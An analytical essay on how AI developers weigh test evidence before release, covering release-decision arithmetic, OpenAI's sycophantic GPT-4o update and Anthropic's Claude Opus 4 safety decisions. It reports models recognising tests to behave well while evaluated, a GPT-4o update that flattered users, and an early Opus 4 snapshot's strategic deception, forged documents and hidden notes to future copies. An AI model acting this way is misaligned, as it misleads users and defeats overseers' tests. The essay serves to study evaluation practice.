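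In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results, long before they state a conclusion. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers require a large difference between exposed and unexposed animals before they call it an effect, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harm. To reduce both kinds of error, they need more animals or a better technique. A decision-maker who receives only the final result cannot see how the researchers balanced these errors.

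Testers of AI models make similar choices. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 transcripts and finds 12 clear cases of deception and 30 borderline ones. The rate is 1.2% without the borderline cases and 4.2% with them, and a tester who fears a missed danger more than a needless delay will lean towards the higher figure. Reporting both figures would preserve much of Jeffrey's division of labour, but a test team makes dozens of these choices for one model, and few executives will read a range for each.

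The wording of a result involves judgment too. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to communicate. When a system card describes a risk as "very low", someone has decided which probabilities count as "very low". Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, takes a middle position, arguing that an ideal scientist who handled probabilities perfectly would not have to make value judgments but sometimes should.

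This disagreement matters less for release decisions than for science in general, because Rudner and Jeffrey agree that actions depend on values, and a release is an action. The open questions are who supplies the values and whether they write them down. Rudner thought that scientists should state their value judgments precisely, because making them unconsciously leaves an essential part of their method out of control.

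### The release rule

A developer can weigh the two possible mistakes by assigning a loss to each. Suppose that a model either has a serious flaw, with probability p, or is sound. Let L be the loss from releasing a flawed model, and D the loss from holding back a sound one, including lost revenue and lost benefits to users. Releasing a sound model and holding back a flawed one each count as zero loss.

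If the developer releases the model, the expected loss is pL. If it holds the model back, the expected loss is (1 − p)D. Releasing is better when

pL < (1 − p)D

which rearranges to

p < D / (D + L)

The limit depends only on the ratio of L to D. If releasing a flawed model is 30 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the limit is 1/31, or 3.2%. The developer must then be at least 96.8% confident that the model is sound. This figure can serve as the threshold in Srivastava and Sah's formula, because they allow probability as one way to express confidence.

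Suppose that experience with earlier models suggests a 5% chance of a serious flaw before any testing. That is above the limit, so the developer should hold the model back. The developer then runs a test that 95% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones pass. Out of 10,000 models like this one, 500 would be flawed, and 200 of those would pass. The other 9,500 would be sound, and 9,025 of those would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 200 in 9,225 chance of being flawed, or about 2.2%. That is below the limit, so the developer should release it.

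The conclusion depends heavily on the 40%. If flawed models can recognise the test and behave well during it, perhaps 90% of them will pass. Then 450 of the 9,475 models that pass (4.7%) are flawed, and the developer should still hold the model back.

| Evidence | Probability of a serious flaw | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5.0% | 1.50D | 0.95D |
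| Pass on a test that 40% of flawed models pass | 2.2% | 0.65D | 0.98D |
| Pass on a test that 90% of flawed models pass | 4.7% | 1.42D | 0.95D |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see how good a test must be. Divide the share of flawed models that pass by the share of sound models that pass. A pass justifies release only if the result is no higher than

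1 / (R × O)

where R is the ratio of L to D and O is the odds of a flaw before the test. Here R is 30 and O is 1 to 19, so the bar is 0.63. The first test scores 0.42 and clears it. The test that flawed models recognise scores 0.95.

Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, recommends measuring how often a test misses flawed models by trying it on a reference model that definitely has the dangerous ability. She writes that companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even that figure will overstate how well the test works if the new model recognises tests and the reference model does not. Anthropic's researchers had already looked for such recognition, known as evaluation awareness, inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, in work the company published in September 2025.

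### When another test is worth the delay

The developer whose model passed the recognisable test still faces a 4.7% chance that the model has a serious flaw. Holding the model back would give the developer an expected loss of 0.95D. Suppose the developer can run a further test of the better kind before deciding, one that flawed models pass only 40% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of a flaw falls to 2.1% and the developer releases it; otherwise, the developer holds it back.

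The developer can still go wrong in two ways. A flawed model might pass, with probability 0.0475 × 0.4, or 1.9%. That would cost 30D, so it adds 0.57D to the expected loss. Or a sound model might fail, with probability 0.9525 × 0.05, or 4.8%, which adds 0.05D. The total is 0.62D, about 0.33D less than without the test, so the test is worth running if it and the delay together cost less than 0.33D. If holding back a sound model would cost $90 million, that limit is about $30 million.

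A second test that flawed models recognise would not change the decision here. Passing it would lower the probability of a flaw only to 4.5%, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. Getting below 3.2% would take eight more passes, assuming each test gave flawed models a fresh chance of being caught, but a model that has recognised one simulation will probably recognise the next. The calculation leaves out the benefit that a failed test could help engineers find what to repair.

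This arithmetic treats a model as either flawed or sound, although real models have many flaws of different sizes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Barrett and colleagues want developers to identify each one and show that it is true enough for the decision. They also want the decision-maker to sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, with evidence that they can explain the safety case, use it to make predictions and revise it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone.

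The most dangerous simplification in the release rule may be treating L as a single number that the company knows. Outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a flawed model, while the company bears most of the losses from delay. If the company counted only a tenth of the harm, L would fall from 30D to 3D and the limit would rise from 3.2% to 25%. The initial 5% probability of a flaw would then be below the limit, so the company would release the model without running any test.

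### What a clean record can show

Testers seldom know what share of flawed models would pass. What they often have is a number of trials in which nothing went wrong. If a model fails at a true rate r, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and r is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

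If a model has no failures in 2,300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.13%. A model with that record could still fail 1,300 times a day across a million daily sessions.

Anthropic's main alignment test has about this many sessions. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, one model investigates the model under test in 2,300 simulated sessions and another scores its behaviour. The sessions come from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, so each scenario accounts for roughly two. If both sessions from a scenario always turned out the same way, the developer would have only 1,150 independent trials, and even a perfectly clean record would leave a limit of 0.26%. For partial resemblance, Kaur uses a standard correction:

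effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a ρ of only 0.1, 2,300 trials provide about as much evidence as 680 independent trials.

The trials must also resemble real use, because even many trials without a failure put no upper limit on the failure rate in kinds of use they left out. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison does not show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

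The number of trials needed rises quickly as the danger gets rarer. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. The regulator needs 915 trials without a failure to choose between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to choose between 0.01% and 0.005%. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

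*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict rare failures after release. Researchers measure how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to each test query, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only recording whether it gave one. From the pattern of the highest probabilities, they forecast how high the worst would be across the far larger number of queries the model will receive after release. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones.

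Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that an upper limit, such as the 0.13% here, can mislead when people use it in a further decision. They recommend using what one already knows and accounting for the whole range of uncertainty in the decision. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 2,300 clean trials is about 0.04%, a third of the limit. Another common starting assumption gives about half that rate. A developer that uses the upper limit as a cautious estimate in its release calculation may hold back a model that it should release.

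### Decisions that a developer cannot reverse

The loss L depends on what the developer can do after a mistake. Suppose L is 30D when nobody can stop the harm once it begins. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, and withdrawing it promptly would prevent 80% of the harm, L falls to 6D and the limit rises to 14%. If the developer publishes the weights, L stays at 30D and the limit at 3.2%. Waiting is also more valuable in the second case, because a developer that holds back the weights can still publish them next month.

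OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release until later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On July 11, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published the models on August 5.

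Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, so ordinary tests would have revealed little about the danger of releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore fine-tuned the model as a well-equipped attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

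The resulting models performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what such models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

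This was better evidence than a count of refusals, since it addressed what outsiders could do with the weights. OpenAI's engineers also had more computing power and experience than most attackers. But the study could only use the methods of 2025, and attackers' methods will improve for as long as copies of the weights exist. The comparison with o3 also depended on the earlier judgment that o3 was below the threshold. The comparison with other open models suggests that the marginal risk of one release is small, but a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could all pass the same test and together add up to a large increase in risk.

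### Emergency use of medicines

US medicines law requires less evidence in an emergency than in ordinary times. To approve a drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. In a declared emergency, it can authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". The product's known and potential benefits must also outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

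In the release rule, an emergency raises D because patients may die while researchers gather evidence. The lower standard also comes with limits that reduce L. On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, for certain patients hospitalised with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and small clinical reports.

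Better evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial that assigned patients to treatments at random. Its researchers announced on June 5 that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In the published results, 27% of the 1,561 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15, citing a large randomised trial and reports of serious heart problems.

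The authorisation had lasted 79 days. The FDA had acted on weak evidence and reversed its decision when strong evidence arrived, which could be seen as a success, but it could not undo the harm to patients who had already taken the drug. The strong evidence existed only because doctors elsewhere had kept enrolling patients in a trial. If every hospital had given the drug to every patient, there would have been no comparison group.

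An AI developer that releases a model to a few partners while testing continues is doing something similar. The comparison gives less support to a full commercial launch, because the developer sells the model it approves, while the FDA does not sell the drugs it authorises. It would also be hard to show that most new models have no adequate alternative, since users could keep using the previous model. The case for urgency is strongest for a model that defends against an existing danger, for example by repairing security flaws before criminals find them.

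### Whether AI policy should wait for evidence

Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to regulate AI. The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden advance could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

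Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can bias policy. Researchers can document familiar, measurable harms more easily than new or diffuse ones, and AI companies control much of the information and choose what to disclose. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They recommend that governments first use regulation to gather information, and they list 15 goals that would help governments identify and study risks.

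In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding, not hype, should determine which measures governments adopt. The group, some of whom had worked on the expert report that informed California's SB 53, also wants policy to produce evidence. They recommend that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal retaliation.

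The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first. Waiting, like a developer's second test, is useful only if it produces evidence that could change the decision, and both groups doubt that enough will appear unless governments ask for it. They differ more over what a lack of evidence means. Casper and colleagues argue that there may be little evidence for a risk because the people best placed to study it have reasons not to. A government that accepts this should give less weight to the lack of evidence, just as a developer should give less weight to a pass on a test that flawed models can recognise. But there would also be no evidence for an imaginary risk, so the argument cannot justify every precaution equally.

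Governments can choose among measures by weighing how much burden each imposes and how easily it can be reversed. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and a legislature can repeal it, so modest evidence is enough. A long ban on a type of model needs a stronger case, because it could deprive people of large benefits. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chatbots that people use for months as advisers or companions. It recommends that companies match their evidence to the chatbot's role, with longer studies for a persistent personal adviser than for a single-task tool. It also recommends that they test reversible safeguards while the stronger evidence develops.

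## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when good scores outweighed testers' doubts

The release rule allows more risk when a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of launching it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it praised users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the launch, but the measurements looked good and the company went ahead.

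OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on May 2, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that Friday mention "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that the company shared no new benchmark scores because the improvements were harder to quantify.

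Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on April 26 that Altman had soon admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

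### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

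A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training uses only two signals:

total reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × user approval

A frank answer about the cereal cafe gets a main score of 0.8 and a user approval score of 0.4, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on the main score, is 0.8, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.66. If w falls to 0.7, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.69 to 0.68, so this small change in weight is enough to make the training favour the flattering answer.

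### What the decision-makers had before them

OpenAI's review produced several kinds of evidence. One came from A/B tests, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
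| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help, and also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough for the update to reach user trials |
| A/B tests | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Anything that experienced staff noticed while using the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
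| Launch test for sycophancy | Nothing, because OpenAI did not have one | None |

OpenAI knew about the problem of sycophancy but had no test for it. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

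The accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but if the employees are right, OpenAI's account understates the warning.

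### Why the scores prevailed

A/B tests score two versions on the same scale, so an executive can see which did better, but there is no such scale for a tester's sense that a model "feels off". OpenAI had no agreed rule for how many uneasy testers should outweigh a favourable A/B test. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block launches. The usual procedure was to follow the scores, so anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to argue for an exception.

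The scores also reflected how often users returned to ChatGPT, which had by then become an important metric for the product team. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

A favourable user trial was poor evidence against sycophancy. The training had rewarded the kind of answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the trial counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures, so a flattering model would tend to do well at both. The testers' impressions were vague, but testers could dislike an answer that users enjoyed, and they were looking for problems that the trial could not detect.

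Averages can also hide harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average rating even if the model made all of them worse. Those users might also give the model a thumbs-up. OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

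OpenAI's decision-makers gave measurements too much weight and neglected their colleagues' experience of how a good version of ChatGPT behaves.

### Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time

A defender of the launch could say that nearly all the formal evidence was favourable and that the testers' complaint was imprecise. OpenAI had already released several updates to the model's personality, and it could reverse this one within a day. Its later statement that the testers "were hinting at something important" was made with hindsight, and people who know the outcome find warnings in remarks that were ambiguous at the time. Testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well.

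Testers' doubts can be stronger evidence about an update than a good trial result. Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that 80% of these win their user trials because flattery is pleasant, compared with 60% of sound updates. An update that wins its trial then has a 6.6% chance of being seriously sycophantic. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, regardless of the trial result. If they are also uneasy about the winning update, the chance rises to about 17%.

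If launching a sycophantic update is three times as bad as holding back a sound one, the limit is 25% and the company should launch. If it is six times as bad, the limit is 14% and the company should wait. If testers are just as uneasy about sound updates as about sycophantic ones, their unease doesn't help tell the two apart. A company could check this by recording its testers' impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

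The case against the launch is based on what OpenAI knew, or could easily have found out, in April. It had just given user approval more influence on training, which made flattery a predictable side effect. In March, Altman had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into it. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

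Waiting would also have done little harm. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, and a delay of a week or two would only have postponed some modest improvements. The company could have used that time to ask the testers what bothered them and to write a rough test for it. The launch therefore looks like a mistake even by the standards of the time, because the testers' unease justified a short delay to investigate, though perhaps not abandoning the update.

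### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its other evaluations and user trials;
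- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI began measuring sycophancy. For GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the scores in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's faster version scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures may overstate the improvement if OpenAI scored answers in much the same way in the tests as in training, because the model had learned to do well by that standard.

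Outside researchers also found progress. In a study cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

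OpenAI also applied its new tests to smaller updates. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new sets of test conversations for an October update, which the company developed while working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI was less consistent in keeping its promise about known limitations. It listed some for a voice update in June 2025, but its notes on changes to ChatGPT's tone in January and March 2026 list none.

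There seems to be no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because testers were uneasy about a model with good scores. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week, but because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited alignment tests. A launch that testers stopped might never become public, so the lack of examples does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

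The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### When a rollback can replace evidence before release

A quick rollback can make up for weak evidence before release if the harm shows early and does little lasting damage before then, and if the developer has a better version to return to. The April update's flattery showed early. OpenAI had released a major update to GPT-4o about once every ten weeks. If this one would otherwise have stayed in use that long, withdrawing it after five days prevented more than 90% of users' exposure to it. But users noticed the problem because it was blatant. They might have mistaken a slightly less flattering version for a friendly one,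 and OpenAI might have kept it for months.

The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

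Some of the most serious allegations about GPT-4o concern the period before the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the model reinforced a man's religious delusions for weeks before he attempted suicide in March 2025. Most of the conversations it describes took place before OpenAI released even GG. No court has established these claims, and reports of crises during long conversations with a chatbot do not prove that the chatbot caused them. But such reports give developers reason not to assume that the previous version is safe merely because it has been in use longer.

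A rollback also cannot reverse what people did on a model's advice. OpenAI says the April version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If someone left a job or stopped a treatment during those five days, restoring the old model would not undo it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a very rare reaction could have affected many people.

Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people are attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes a man who believed GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and called its removal "evil". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give users at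 least several months to move to another model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A version is easiest to withdraw in its first few days, when the developer knows least about harms that take weeks to develop.

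## Claude Opus 4 and the danger that could not be ruled out

A rollback like OpenAI's would do little good if a model had already helped someone make a pathogen. A month after the rollback, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell from its tests whether the model posed this danger. On May 22, 2025, it released the model under ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels", which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic had never applied this level before, and it said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at the second level.

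Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused on biology because of the possible scale of a pandemic.

ASL-3 covers misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic guards against misuse with classifiers, separate language models that scan what users ask and what Claude writes and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to guard against theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

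### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Anthropic sorts its tests of dangerous capabilities into two kinds. A rule-out test sets a level that any dangerous model should reach, so a model that falls short probably lacks the ability. A rule-in test sets a higher level, and a model that reliably reaches it probably has the ability. A model that reaches the lower level but not the higher one may or may not have the ability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

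The table shows some of the biological results for both models. The scores on the long virology tasks count the best of five attempts.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 64% |
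| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 scored well below the limit on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. The image questions were no longer informative, since even the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Sonnet 4 scored in the undecided range on both virology tasks, so Anthropic needed its other evidence to keep that model at the second level.

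Under the policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show with strong evidence that the model is unlikely to reach it. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which people who want to restrict a product have to show that it is dangerous. If the test results are inconclusive, the model cannot launch without the stronger safeguards. The policy also gives Anthropic a reason to build better tests, since a poor one may leave it paying for safeguards it does not need.

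A rule like this is sensible when the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm. Suppose they cost C and would prevent a loss of B if the model has in fact crossed the threshold. With p as the probability that it has, the company should apply them when

p > C / B

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a loss of $5 billion, they are worth adding when the probability of that loss without them is above 1%. Holding the model back would cost much more than the safeguards, so it would require stronger evidence of danger.

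Anthropic also had to rule out the next threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Failing to do so would have had very different consequences. Anthropic had not yet worked out what the fourth level of safeguards would contain, so it would have had no ready way to release the model. Yet some of the evidence was thin. One expert questioned the model over two days, and Anthropic itself described a test of creative biology as a weak signal. Its conclusion that Opus 4 was far from this threshold may well be right, but the company had the most to lose from an inconclusive result here.

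The third-level safeguards were ready because Anthropic had planned for them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get stronger protection even if nobody had shown that the model needed it. The system card gives a different order of events, in which the failure to rule out the danger led to the decision. Both accounts could be true if the tests confirmed an existing plan, but then a somewhat lower score for Opus 4 would probably have changed nothing at launch. Test results had influenced the decision earlier, when the trend in Sonnet 3.7's results persuaded the company to prepare.

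### The uplift trial

Anthropic's trial measured how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 participants through two outside companies and gave them up to two days to write a plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

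The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The Opus 4 group averaged 63% ± 13%, about 2.5 times the control score, and the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% ± 11%, about 1.7 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

The result for Opus 4 was therefore below 2.8, the limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable. Taken literally, the trial ruled out the danger, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit. Anthropic was right, because the trial was so small. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, which is well within its margin, the multiple would have been more than 3.

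The full range of plausible multiples for Opus 4 depends on what the ± figures measure. If they are 95% margins of error, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard deviations among nine participants, it is about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include 2.8. Anthropic would have needed somewhere between 120 and 270 people in each group to exclude 2.8, assuming the true multiple is 2.53.

The trial also could not have shown a fivefold uplift, the main figure Anthropic had set as worrying. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced a multiple of only 4. The trial could only reassure Anthropic or leave the question open.

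The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. It is fair evidence that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4, although the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot. It is poor evidence of the exact size of the effect. The trial also didn't measure the skill, materials and persistence someone would need to carry out a plan, and Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for the real danger. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

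### Apollo Research's advice on an early snapshot

The biological tests concerned people who might misuse the model. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to check whether an early snapshot would misbehave on its own. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when questioned, and in some tests it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally.

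Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and they attributed most of it to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts too readily. Apollo's tests were likely to expose this weakness, since most of them used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, the staff found that they had accidentally omitted from training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. After they restored it and made several other changes, the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

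Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card, but it had no results from Apollo's tests of the version it released. It inferred from its own simulated conversations, some of them similar to Apollo's scenarios, that the final model behaved roughly like other released models.

A result from an early snapshot applies to the final model only if someone can explain what changed in between. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because the company found a cause, corrected it and saw improvement on related tests. But it believed that obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", and nobody reran Apollo's tests on the final model to measure what remained. Rerunning even some of them would have been a more direct check than the related tests.

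Anthropic used its snapshots more cautiously in biology, where its internal capability report recorded the highest score that any snapshot had achieved. The difference makes sense because attackers may be able to recover an ability that later training has hidden, whereas training can genuinely reduce a tendency. But the policy also had no threshold for deception, so Anthropic did not have to prove that the final model was free of it. If the burden of proof had been the same as in biology, the missing results would have counted against the release.

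It is hard to tell how much difference Apollo's findings made. Anthropic already knew about the behaviour and would probably have tried to correct it anyway. The findings may have added urgency, or mainly confirmed what the staff believed.

### How the biological evidence developed

In May 2025 Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the extra safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, and called the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the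 time such studies finished.

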